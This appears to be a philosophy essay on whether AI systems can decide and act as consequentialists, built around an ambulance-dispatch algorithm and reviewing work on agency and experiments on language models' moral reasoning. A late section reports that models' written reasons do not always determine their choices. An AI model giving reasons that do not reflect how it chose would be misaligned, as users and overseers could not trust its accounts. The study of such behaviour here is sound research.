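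Calculating expected value is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding as consequentialism recommends. A nurse who always treats the patient who isn't breathing first may do as much good as anyone could without calculating anything. A dispatcher who spends ten minutes on a perfect calculation while two patients deteriorate has decided badly, and so has one who does the arithmetic correctly but uses careless estimates.

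### Actual and expected outcomes

Consequentialists also disagree about the criterion of rightness. Some say that whether an act is right depends on its actual results, and others say it depends on the act's expected value. A case Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows the difference between these views. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A is certain to bring a partial cure. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is lethal, but she can't tell which is which. For illustration, suppose the partial cure is worth 80, the complete cure 100 and death −1,000.

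- Drug A: 80
- Drug B: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −1,000) = −450
- Drug C: the same, −450

A maximiser picks drug A, as any sensible doctor would. But on the actual-outcome version of consequentialism, drug A is the wrong choice, and the doctor knows this in advance, because either B or C would turn out better by 20. B would have a higher expected value than A only if she were more than 98% sure that B was the cure.

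Suppose a hospital had another machine that chose between B and C by tossing a coin. On the actual-outcome version, this machine would do the right thing for about half the patients and kill the rest. The maximiser would never do the right thing by that standard, but all its patients would live. Nobody who wanted a good machine would choose the coin-tosser, even though it would do the right thing more often.

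Defenders of the actual-outcome version can reply that this also confuses criterion with procedure. They can agree that the doctor should decide by expected value but deny that this makes her choice right. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, sees some sense in their position, because harms that were only possible matter less to people's well-being than harms that happened. He regards the dispute as unsettled, but agrees that expected value matters more when we are deciding, since telling people to do whatever will turn out best doesn't help them much. The expected-outcome version has the advantage that someone who does what it recommends also does what it counts as right.

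Jackson's case doesn't show that expected value is the only sensible way to deal with uncertainty. A very cautious rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, would also choose drug A. But it would still choose drug A if the alternative had a 99.9% chance of a complete cure and otherwise gave a result worth 79. A bolder rule, which picks whatever will probably turn out better, can take too much risk. In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein adapt Jackson's case so that one drug relieves an irritating rash while the other will very likely cure it but might kill the patient at once. The bolder rule recommends the second drug. Expected value avoids both mistakes because it weights the value of each result by its probability.

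A maximiser that chose well but was unlucky acted wrongly under the actual-outcome version of consequentialism, but rightly under the expected-outcome version, provided its estimates were sound. The one that sent an ambulance to a patient who would have recovered anyway is an example. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because both sides can accept that the result was terrible and that the service has no reason yet to change the algorithm. Those who think Alice was wrong to buy the runaway's bus ticket still excuse her, but neither version settles whether a maximiser is the kind of thing that could need an excuse.

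The proviso about sound estimates matters because whether an act is wrong can depend on how the probabilities are determined. Hooker lists several things that could determine them: what the decider believes, what people around her believe, or what the available evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a case in which Bob feeds his children rotten meat, failing to notice the rot only because he isn't paying attention. His son Don feeds some to his sister, not knowing that rotten meat makes people sick. If only foreseen consequences count, neither acted wrongly. If foreseeable consequences count, only Bob did. If the actual likelihood of harm counts, both did.

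A dispatch program that receives a report of chest pain and fails to use it is like Bob, and one whose designers never gave it any data on chest pain is like Don. Either program might select the option with the highest expected value by its own numbers, while a better-informed dispatcher might see at once that it had chosen badly. So even on the expected-outcome version, "it maximised expected value" doesn't establish that the choice was right. The evidence-based reading seems the most useful for machines, because otherwise designers could make a program's choices right just by giving it worse data.

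### Why people should usually follow rules

Hooker gives the case against calculating expected values in everyday decisions. A person would need to know all her options, what each might lead to, and how good and how probable each result would be. Some of this information is impossible to get or not worth getting. Hooker imagines someone choosing between two cheap bicycles for getting to work. If he spends months researching them and meanwhile loses 45 minutes every working day by walking, he loses more than he would have by choosing the worse bicycle.

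People also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and they are biased in their own favour. Someone who stands to gain from a decision will tend to underestimate how likely it is to hurt others, and how much. Since nearly everyone knows this about everyone else, general reliance on calculation would destroy trust. If people stole and broke promises whenever they were convinced it was for the best, we would have to spend much of our time protecting ourselves and would have little reason to cooperate. Hooker concludes that the decision procedure with the best consequences consists largely of dispositions to follow common-sense rules against attacking people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. He says virtually all consequentialists agree.

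The other reasons against calculation concern what it does to the person who calculates. Railton imagines a husband, John, who explains his devotion to his wife by saying that people should help where they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else does. She would naturally feel hurt. Railton contrasts him with Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. Juan adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, but only when a friend presses him. Juan can be both a sophisticated consequentialist and a good husband because he doesn't treat his marriage as a means to the general good.

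Bernard Williams raised a deeper objection, using the example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man saves his wife because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has had "one thought too many". Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, calls this the integrity objection, because Williams believed that utilitarianism undermines the commitments that hold a person's life together. Grau doesn't think the distinction between criterion and procedure answers it. Even if utilitarians let the man save his wife without calculating, they justify the permission by its contribution to the general good, and Grau finds that justification troubling in itself. He does credit Railton with a very sophisticated reply. Railton thinks Juan's love is no less genuine just because he would try to change if he learned that it did more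 harm than good. Williams would probably object even to making the love subject to that test.

### Which of these reasons apply to machines

Cook's workshop paper, *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, argues that the right procedure for a moral agent depends on its capacities, so some artificial agents should decide differently from humans. Consequentialists have good reason to agree. If people should avoid calculating utility because they do it badly, that reason doesn't apply to something that does it well. Sidgwick suggested that a small group who were better at calculating utility might act on their calculations, as an "esoteric morality", while everyone else followed ordinary rules. A fast program with no interests of its own looks like a good candidate for that group.

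Some of Hooker's reasons don't apply to a computer, which can compare thousands of options in seconds and rarely makes arithmetic errors. But someone still has to supply the options, values and probabilities, and speed doesn't help with that. Asking an emergency caller one more question may improve an estimate but delay the ambulance, whether a person or a program asks it.

Bias is harder to assess. A maximiser doesn't favour itself unless its value function includes its own interests, but it can favour its owner just as reliably, as the fee-maximising dispatcher did. Removing bias wouldn't restore all of the trust that Hooker worries about, because people would still be unsure whether to rely on an impartial program that breaks promises whenever that would produce a better expected outcome. A heart attack patient who learns that a promised ambulance may be diverted to a better use may decide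 to drive to hospital instead.

The objections about friendship and integrity seem to have the least force. Grau argues that designers largely decide whether a robot has projects and commitments that could conflict with impartial morality, and that they can leave these out. A robot without them would lose nothing by always serving the general good. Grau adds that it might be wrong to build a robot that has them and then require it to subordinate everything to utilitarian calculation. On the integrity objection, then, a machine may be better suited than a person to acting as a utilitarian.

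Grau's main example comes from the film *I, Robot*. A robot can rescue either a detective, Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of surviving, or a young girl, who has an 11% chance. It rescues Spooner, and the experience leaves him prejudiced against all robots. If each life counts equally, the robot chose correctly, because rescuing Spooner had the higher expected value. Rescuing the girl would have been better only if her survival was worth more than about four times as much as his. Grau considers this possibility, since she had longer to live and more people who would miss her, but he thinks Spooner is really objecting that the robot calculated at all. That objection is a version of "one thought too many", and it is hard to see why it should apply to a robot that loved neither of them.

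According to Grau, the remaining objection is on behalf of the people affected. He follows John Rawls, who complained that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by letting other people's gains outweigh one person's suffering. If a doctor kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, it makes no difference to the patient whether the doctor is a human or a robot. Grau concludes that we shouldn't build robots that treat people as utilitarians would. But this is an objection to utilitarianism's criterion of right action, so it applies to humans and machines alike. It gives people who reject it no reason to stop a machine from calculating.

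Shulman and colleagues suggest another difference when they discuss the special problems of machines built to implement one ethical theory, compared with people who profess it. A human utilitarian who concludes that she should kill a patient for his organs will usually suspect that she has made a mistake. Her habits and feelings check her theory, as Hare thinks they should. A maximiser has no such check unless its designers add one.

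### What machines can't compute

Even a very fast, completely impartial machine would face limits on computation. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows as the problems get bigger. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) applies this classification to moral decisions, using the following classes.

- Problems in P are the manageable ones. The number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
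- NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that works for all cases of any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.
- PSPACE-complete problems need only a reasonable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. They are at least as hard as anything in NP, and probably harder.
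- Undecidable problems are ones that no algorithm can solve in every case, however long it runs.

Stenseke first simplifies the consequentialist's task by imagining a machine with access to an oracle that immediately gives the value of the outcome of any act or plan. To choose a single act, as in the dispatch example, the machine consults the oracle once for each option, so doubling the number of options doubles the time it takes.

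The work grows much faster if the machine can combine acts into plans. If the value of a plan can't be worked out from the values of its parts, the machine has to evaluate every plan separately. There are many more plans to evaluate if the order of the acts also matters, as it does when a medic can give a drug before or after moving a patient.

| Available acts | Single acts | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, if order matters |
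|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A machine that checked a billion plans every second would need about 210 years for the last of these. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in under three months, but a few more available acts would make the problem too large for it too.

Real machines have no oracle, so they also have to work out what their acts would cause. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which events make which others more or less likely. Stenseke sketches one for a runaway trolley, in which a public holiday affects the number of operators on duty, which affects their stress, which affects the chance of an accident. The probabilities are easy to compute when the events form a simple chain, but for networks in general, computing them exactly is NP-hard, and so is approximating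 them to a guaranteed accuracy.

Acting over time on incomplete information is harder still. The planner that dealt with Hal's insulin always knew whether Hal was alive and how long he had to wait. When a machine can't observe everything relevant, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps and undecidable for an unlimited future. A consequentialist who cares about all future consequences seems to face the undecidable problem.

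Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. His results support this if "perfect" means finding the best available course of action in every situation. But they describe worst cases, and he points out that a problem with few options may be easy even if it belongs to a hard class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving NP-hard problems exactly, but nobody has proved it. The undecidability result doesn't depend on that assumption. Many hard problems also have fast approximate solutions, but someone has to decide how close to the best is close enough. If the best plan is worth 100, fast methods might guarantee a plan worth only 50, and the mathematics doesn't show whether that would be morally acceptable.

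In any open-ended situation, a real "maximiser" can only select the best option from a short list, using rough probabilities. Its designers use rules of thumb to decide what goes on the list and how far ahead to look, so it relies on the same kinds of shortcuts that consequentialists recommend to people. These limits don't refute consequentialism as a criterion of right action, since an act can be the best available even if nobody could have worked that out. They count only against the hope that a machine could use the criterion directly as its decision procedure.

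### When one algorithm makes many decisions

Expected value depends on the probability of each outcome if the program selects a given option, and philosophers disagree about how to understand that "if". Greene and Levinstein introduce the problem through the example of Molly, who believes that one presidential candidate would do much more good than the other. Her vote almost certainly won't change the result, and voting is inconvenient, so standard act consequentialism may tell her to stay at home. Many people would ask her what would happen if everyone stayed at home.

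Rule consequentialists, including Hooker, respond by judging acts by rules, and rules by the consequences of most people accepting them. In an earlier book, Hooker took "most people" to mean 90% of the population, because a code designed for universal acceptance would have no rules for dealing with wrongdoers. He has admitted that he worries about how to define the "overwhelming majority" his theory relies on. Greene and Levinstein think this kind of arbitrariness is a sign that the approach is mistaken. They still evaluate individual acts, but change how they calculate an act's expected value.

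The usual method, causal decision theory, judges a choice only by what it would cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, judges a choice by the outcomes it is evidence for, which can lead to strange recommendations. Suppose a gene protects people from kidney disease and also makes them inclined to take vitamins, which do nothing for the kidneys. Health is worth 10, disease is worth 1, and taking vitamins subtracts 1. The chance of being healthy is 0.6 for people who take vitamins and 0.4 for people who don't. Evidential decision theory scores taking them at (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 0) = 5.4 and not taking them at (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 1) = 4.6, so it recommends taking the useless vitamins.

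Greene and Levinstein use a newer alternative called functional decision theory, which takes into account both what a choice would cause and what others using the same decision procedure would choose. In their example, a woman called Aomame and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. According to causal decision theory, Aomame should defect, because she can't affect her twin's choice and will do better by defecting whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons in the same way, and they get $1 each. But the twins are like two computers running the same program. If Aomame's procedure led her to cooperate, her twin's would do the same, and they would get $5 each. According to functional decision theory, she should therefore cooperate.

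Generalised act consequentialism combines this theory with a moral value function. On this view, an act is right if it has the best expected consequences, given that other people who make decisions in a similar way will choose similarly. Molly should vote if enough of her candidate's supporters make decisions the way she does.

It is debatable how far any two people decide in the same way, but with software there may be no doubt. Imagine that 100 ambulance services run identical copies of a program that can order extra oxygen. Each extra order saves an expected 0.01 lives locally. The supplier can meet up to 50 extra orders, and any more would cause a national shortage that costs three lives. A copy that expects the other 99 to order can't prevent the shortage by holding back, and one that expects none of them to order can't cause it. Either way, causal reasoning favours ordering. All 100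 copies do so, with a net result of (100 × 0.01) − 3 = −2 lives. A copy that counted the other copies' outputs as depending on its own would compare −2 with 0, and none of them would order. (The best result would be for exactly 50 to order, but identical programs with identical inputs can't divide themselves up like that. The designers would have to give them different instructions or let them choose at random.)

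Defenders of causal decision theory can object that one copy's choice doesn't affect the others, so each copy still does slightly more good by ordering. Greene and Levinstein don't claim to have refuted this as a general view of rational choice. They claim only that functional decision theory makes better sense of the question "what if everyone did that?" The objection is also less persuasive to the program's designer, because her choice causes the orders of all 100 copies. Even on the causal view, she should build a program that holds back from ordering.

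Cases between Aomame's twin and a complete stranger are harder. Greene and Levinstein's theory has a parameter for how similar two procedures must be before their outputs count as dependent, and they let moral philosophers adjust it to fit their convictions. They see this flexibility as a strength, but it looks a lot like the arbitrariness they criticise in rule consequentialism. Identical copies avoid the problem only while their inputs match. If two ambulance services run the same software but have different callers, the theory doesn't yet specify how closely their choices are linked.

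Greene and Levinstein mention, but don't develop, the idea that the same reasoning applies to one program's decisions at different times. A dispatch algorithm that considers each promise separately may calculate that breaking a particular one would do slightly more good and hardly affect patients' trust. If it treated all such decisions as linked, it would have to count the effects of patients learning that it breaks promises whenever doing so would do slightly more good. It might then keep the promise, even though its value function has no penalty for breaking one.

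## Whether selecting an option amounts to acting

Consequentialists offer advice on how to decide, which is useful only to something that makes decisions. A moral agent must first be an agent, which means that it acts and isn't merely involved in events. Himma illustrates the difference with a tree, which grows leaves without acting, whereas people and dogs act. When the dispatch algorithm selects the crash, an ambulance goes there. Philosophers disagree about what more the algorithm would need for its selection to count as an act, with answers ranging from almost nothing to consciousness.

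### Minimal agency

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa defends an undemanding account of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. On this account, an agent is a system that is distinct from its environment and does something there by itself, according to some goal or norm. Semler notes that even bacteria can qualify.

The dispatch algorithm probably qualifies too, if it sends ambulances without waiting for approval. If a person has to confirm every dispatch, it is less clear that the algorithm does anything by itself. A thermostat might also qualify, since it keeps a room at a set temperature. *Agency from a causal perspective* contrasts thermostats, which can choose only the heater's output, with people, who can take a wide range of physical and verbal actions. The dispatch algorithm is closer to the thermostat in this respect,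 although its outputs matter much more.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while programs trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples of correct answers, are not. Both kinds learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning adjusts outputs according to how good their results are. Suppose one program learns to copy experienced dispatchers, and another receives a reward for each patient who survives. If the dispatchers have a habit that leads to deaths, the first program will learn it, whereas the second will tend to avoid it.

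Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that some reinforcement learners can reasonably be said to act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their environment to search forward through what might happen.

The dispatch algorithm has learned nothing, because its designers wrote its rule. But it compares what each option would lead to, which is a very short forward search. If the search is what matters, it is hard to see why the algorithm's origins should count against it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) supports this view by holding that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The dispatch algorithm does this when it estimates the patients' chances under each option. A simple reinforcement learner that has only learned which response earns the most reward in each situation has no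 such model, so it would be an agent for Butlin but not on this definition. The dispatch algorithm might be an agent on this definition but not for Butlin.

### Moral agency without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three conditions for agency. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features someone chooses to look at when describing it.

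To someone who sees only the incoming calls and outgoing addresses, the dispatch algorithm is interactive. It isn't autonomous if it does nothing until a call arrives, and it isn't adaptable if its rules never change. The designers could easily fix both by adding a timer that moves idle ambulances to busier districts and having the program revise its survival estimates every night using hospital records. For that observer, the program would then meet all three conditions. But the designers can see that one fixed set of instructions produces every revision, so at their level of abstraction the program still isn't adaptable.

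*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference to argue, against Floridi and Sanders, that a program controlled by a table it can't modify is not a moral agent from its designer's point of view, however it looks to users. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the same might be true of people, since a neuroscientist who knew all the rules by which brains learn might not see anyone as adaptable either.

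They also think that an agent can be a moral agent without free will or mental states, which they call "mind-less morality". They set a threshold on the features under observation. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For example, the threshold might be that no dispatch may be expected to save at least 0.05 fewer lives than the best alternative. The life-saving algorithm always respects this threshold, so it is good. The fee-maximising one is evil because it sends the ambulance to the lone patient, which saves an expected 0.1 fewer lives than sending it to the crash.

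This sorts the two programs sensibly, but someone had to choose the threshold, and a single violation in 10,000 dispatches would make a program evil. It is also unclear what "evil" adds to "below standard", since the driver's faulty brake fell below a standard too. A brake that tested itself and adjusted its own settings might meet all three conditions without becoming a candidate for blame. Floridi and Sanders might agree, because they separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They accept that this enlarges the class of moral agents, which for them can include animals and organisations. But their moral agents therefore needn't be moral agents in the sense that matters for the driver.

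Deborah Johnson, whose criticism Popa discusses, objects that their level of abstraction leaves out the important fact that people designed these systems to do a job within a society. She would call the systems moral entities, not moral agents. Popa agrees that the description is incomplete but doesn't think this rules out non-moral agency.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most philosophers of action have started from human beings, which, as the philosopher Pacherie points out, makes it difficult to explain simpler kinds of agency. On the standard theory, which owes much to Donald Davidson, an event is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. In Popa's example, someone takes coffee from the cupboard because she wants a cup and believes the coffee is there.

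The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. A dispatcher might want to send the ambulance to the crash, but the thought of abandoning the other patient might make his hand shake so badly that he hits the crash button before deciding to. His desire would have caused the dispatch, but he wouldn't have dispatched the ambulance intentionally. The algorithm usually passes this part of the test, because it selects the crash's address by comparing totals as its designers intended. It would fail if the calculation overheated the processor and the machine fell back on a default address that happened to be the crash's.

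It is harder to say whether the algorithm has beliefs and desires. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose three criteria for agency in computer systems: actions grounded in beliefs and desires, coherent actions that follow from a model of the world, and actions whose causes can be traced. The dispatch algorithm does well on the last two, so the dispute is mainly about the first.

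The number 0.5 in the algorithm's memory plays part of the role of a belief, because the caller's report helps to produce it and it helps to determine where the ambulance goes. Functionalist theories identify beliefs by such causes and effects. But a human dispatcher who thinks the victims have an even chance may also call the fire brigade, warn the hospital and ask the caller another question, while the algorithm's 0.5 affects only where the ambulance goes. Functionalism doesn't specify how many connections a state needs to count as a belief. Critics could also argue that the number is about the victims only because the designers use it that way, just as a line on a map represents a coast only because people read it as one.

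The value function more plausibly counts as a desire, at least on the popular account named after David Hume, which defines a desire as whatever combines with belief to produce action, whether or not it involves any feeling. The value function fits this definition, because if the designers change it to count fees instead of lives and leave the probabilities alone, the ambulance goes somewhere else.

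Intentions fit less well, because they usually involve some commitment to a plan. Suppose the algorithm recalculates every minute and finds, with the ambulance halfway to the crash, that the chance of saving the victims has dropped from 0.5 to 0.44. The crash is now worth 0.88, just less than the lone patient's 0.9, so the ambulance turns round. If the next report raises the estimate to 0.46, the ambulance heads back to the crash. A person who had formed an intention would normally need a better reason to abandon it. The "dutiful" search and rescue program has something closer to an intention, because it is committed to the assigned victim.

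### Interpretation, consciousness and borrowed goals

Daniel Dennett calls it "the intentional stance" when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything we can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The dispatch algorithm qualifies because someone who assumes that it wants to save as many people as possible, and knows what callers have told it, can predict where it will send the ambulance.

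One difficulty is that several interpretations can fit the same behaviour, as when the promise-keeping and fee-maximising algorithms both chose the lone patient. Another is that the stance works for thermostats. We can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, although we could predict its behaviour just as well from a wiring diagram.

*Discovering Agents* builds on Dennett but adds a causal test. Besides being describable as pursuing a goal, a system must change its behaviour when different actions would achieve that goal. The paper's example is a mouse that chooses where to go based on how icy the ground is and where the cheese tends to be. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got cheese, it would no longer adapt its decision. The dispatch algorithm passes as long as its estimates keep up with changes in its circumstances. A printed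 instruction to attend the larger number of victims would fail, because it would still direct help to the crash if the victims there had almost no chance of surviving.

Himma requires much more, at least of moral agents. He says that they must be able to choose their acts freely and to know right from wrong, and he thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness. Choosing freely requires at least being the direct cause of one's behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B hasn't freely chosen what he does next. Whether the algorithm resembles B is debatable, because its calculation is the last step before the ambulance sets off, but its designers decided in advance how it would calculate.

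Himma's main reason for requiring consciousness is that praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. This argument is about accountability and doesn't settle whether something without feelings could act. Semler argues that it could. People often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. In another of Semler's examples, Kaitlyn feels nothing in particular in believing that Switzerland is a country, but the belief still leads her to pack her passport for Zurich. These examples show that an individual action or belief needn't be conscious. But the drivers and Kaitlyn are conscious beings, so someone who agrees with Himma could say that their unconscious states count as beliefs only because they belong to a conscious mind. Semler's case against this relies more on the leading theories of belief, none of which seems to mention consciousness.

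Popa is more concerned with whose goals an algorithm has than with whether it has any. Animals have goals such as survival, even if they can't represent them, and evolution can explain these goals. A machine's goals come from the people who built it to solve some problem. It may set goals of its own, but only as steps towards the ones its designers gave it. Even if scientists created artificial organisms that could reproduce, Popa would explain their offspring by the aims of the research project, since the researchers might have found reproduction more efficient than making each generation from scratch. Her main example is a program that monitors mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is ambiguous. To explain this caution, we need to know both how the program works and that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

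One objection is that people get goals from others too. A soldier who carries an order to the next village pursues his commander's goal, but the walking is still his own action. Popa can accept this, because she allows that AI systems have a kind of agency and denies only that it is moral agency. Unlike the dispatch algorithm, which has one value function and no means of questioning it, the soldier could also question or refuse the order, and he cares about other things. This difference seems a better reason to doubt the algorithm's agency than the origin of its goal, and it wouldn't apply to every possible machine.

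### Calculating expected value or merely fitting the pattern

The dispatch algorithm calculates expected values, and engineers can find the calculation in its code. Other systems may make the same choices without calculating them. For example, a rule could send the ambulance to the crash whenever the chance of saving both victims is more than half the chance of saving the lone patient. The rule always gives the same answer as the algorithm for calls like these, but it contains no value function. If the service decided to count years of life instead of lives, engineers could change the algorithm's value function, but they would have to rewrite the rule.

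Economists often describe people as maximising expected utility, and a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s seems to justify this. The theorem covers preferences between gambles with known probabilities and assumes that these preferences meet four conditions.

- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
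- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers. If a service prefers the crash to the lone patient, it still does when there is a one-in-ten chance that a flooded road will stop the ambulance reaching either.

The theorem says that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that

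$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_{o} p_A(o) \times u(o) \geq \sum_{o} p_B(o) \times u(o)$$

The chooser likes A at least as much as B exactly when A's expected value according to *u* is at least as high as B's. Only the zero and the unit of *u* are arbitrary.

The way to find *u* shows what the theorem means. For an ambulance service, we can set the value of saving two people at 1 and the value of saving nobody at 0. The value of saving one person is then the probability *p* at which the service is indifferent between saving one for certain and a gamble that saves two with probability *p* and otherwise nobody. This is 0.5 if the service counts lives equally, and 1/1.7, or about 0.59, if it thinks a second rescue adds only 0.7 as much as the first.

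The numbers come from the preferences, so they needn't exist anywhere in the service and don't explain its choices. A dispatcher who goes by instinct, a printed table and a program that does the sums could all have the same pattern of preferences, and the same *u* would represent all three. The theorem proves that consistent preferences can be represented as maximising something, but it doesn't show how the chooser arrives at them.

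If someone can choose what counts as an outcome after the event, even requiring consistency rules out little. A storm always maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the storm does and 0 to everything else. Describing the storm this way is uninformative, because the function can't be used to predict anything before the storm has passed.

How much this matters depends on the theory of agency. For Dennett, the printed table may be as good a candidate for agency as the program, if treating it as having goals helps to predict its recommendations. On the standard theory, whether a choice is an action depends on what caused it, and the table contains nothing that looks like a desire. But the standard theory doesn't require an agent to calculate expected value either. The nurse who first treats the patient who isn't breathing does no arithmetic, but her beliefs and desires cause what she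 does.

### Systems trained by reward

Roff compared reinforcement learners with utilitarians but left open whether these programs maximise anything. Training strengthens behaviour that leads to more reward, so the program is likely to act in ways that earned reward during training, but it need not calculate reward when it acts. Similarly, natural selection gives moths camouflage because well-hidden moths leave more offspring, though moths don't calculate how many offspring they will have. In many applications, the reward signal is present only during training.

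Suppose engineers train a program on simulated emergencies and reward it for every life saved. It might learn to estimate each patient's chances and compare the totals, or it might learn to go wherever there are more victims. If going to the larger group was always the better choice in the simulation, both programs would earn the same reward, and the engineers couldn't tell from the training records which one they had produced. The programs would differ only in a case unlike those in the simulation, such as a remote district where two crash victims each had a 0.3 chance of survival and a lone patient elsewhere had a 0.9 chance. The first program would compare an expected 0.6 lives saved with 0.9 and go to the lone patient, while the second would go to the crash.

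Some reinforcement learners do calculate, most clearly those that search forward with a model of their environment. Butlin thinks these may act for reasons. Others learn an estimate of how much reward each action will bring and pick the highest, without working out what would happen in between. Engineers call all of these programs "agents", but the name is not evidence about how they work. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers were already using the word in 1995, well before modern neural networks. It treats reinforcement learning's success at tasks that seem to involve autonomous action, like video games and robotics, as only weak evidence for agency.

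### The reasons that language models give

Engineers train language models to predict text and then usually train them further, often with rewards. Nobody can tell from a model's code how it makes a choice, but unlike most programs, it can produce reasons for that choice.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave 85 language models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two people or groups. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. The models produced 425,600 responses. Another language model sorted the reasons they gave into 16 types, half consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and half deontological, meaning based on duties, rights or fairness. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a small sample.

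Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, so +1 means entirely consequentialist reasoning and −1 entirely deontological. The average was +0.230 when models gave their reasons after deciding and +0.052 when they reasoned first. Reasoning first was therefore less consequentialist, but still slightly consequentialist on average, although the researchers describe it as favouring deontology.

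The order also affected the decisions. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.641 when they decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first. So they saved more people when their stated reasons were less consequentialist. These results are compatible, because treating every life as equal counts as a deontological reason here but is also a good reason to save the larger group. It is also debatable whether saving someone because of past contributions should count as consequentialist, since those contributions aren't a consequence of saving anyone.

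Since the decisions changed, writing reasons first probably affects what a model chooses. (The researchers also changed a heading in the prompt from "Scratchpad" to "Reasoning" when the decision came first, so the order may not explain the whole difference.) But this doesn't show that a model chooses for the reasons it writes. In one response, a model choosing whether to save five men or five homeless people wrote that it might be slightly better to save the group with higher social standing, but then saved the homeless people. Reasons that a model writes after its decision can't have caused that decision, though they may describe what did. Samway and colleagues warn that models don't always base their answers on the reasoning they write down.

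Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tried to give a model a moral outlook through training. They started with Mistral-7B, a small 2023 language model they had trained to be helpful but not safe. They wrote four "constitutions" of ten principles each, based respectively on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. A larger model rewrote answers to harmful requests so that the answers fitted one of the constitutions. The researchers then trained a copy of Mistral-7B on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

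They then tested each copy on 360 statements about ethics, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". They also measured how often it gave harmful answers to 240 dangerous requests.

| Model | Utilitarian statements: agreed with utilitarianism | Deontological statements: agreed with deontology | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constitutional training | 61% | 63% | 92.1% |
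| Consequentialist constitution | 82% | 13% | 7.8% |
| Deontological constitution | 16% | 63% | 6.3% |

The training never included statements like these, so it is impressive that training the model to refuse harmful requests on consequentialist grounds made it endorse consequentialism in general. The deontological training mostly reduced agreement with utilitarianism, although agreement with deontology rose to 96% in a version whose safety examples were all about harassment.

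However, the two models responded almost identically to dangerous requests, and the small difference between them wasn't statistically significant. This is partly because they learned to give different reasons for the same decision. When the request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the consequentialist training answer refused because it would cause pain and erode trust, and the deontological one refused because everyone has inviolable dignity. The statements tested what the models would endorse, and a model that endorses maximising happiness may not choose by estimating how much happiness each option would produce.

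To find out how a language model chooses, researchers would have to change the facts and see whether its choice changes. The dilemmas in the 2025 study involved certain deaths and no probabilities, so the results couldn't distinguish a model that weighs chances from one that simply saves the larger group. A better test would use the two ambulance calls, keep the lone patient's chance at 0.9, and gradually lower the crash victims' chance from 0.5. If a model wrote out the expected values correctly but still chose the crash at 0.3, its stated reasons would not have determined its choice. If it switched to the lone patient at 0.45, its choice would at least depend on the right facts, but it might still be following the rule about half the lone patient's chance, which gives the same switching point.

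## Whether a maximiser can act for moral reasons

The promise-keeping and fee-maximising versions of the dispatch algorithm both send the ambulance to the lone patient. Suppose this is the right choice because of the call handler's promise to her. The fee-maximising version then makes the right choice only by luck, because she happens to bring in more money. The promise-keeping version seems to do better, but it is debatable whether it keeps the promise for a moral reason or merely contains a number that somebody else put there for a moral reason.

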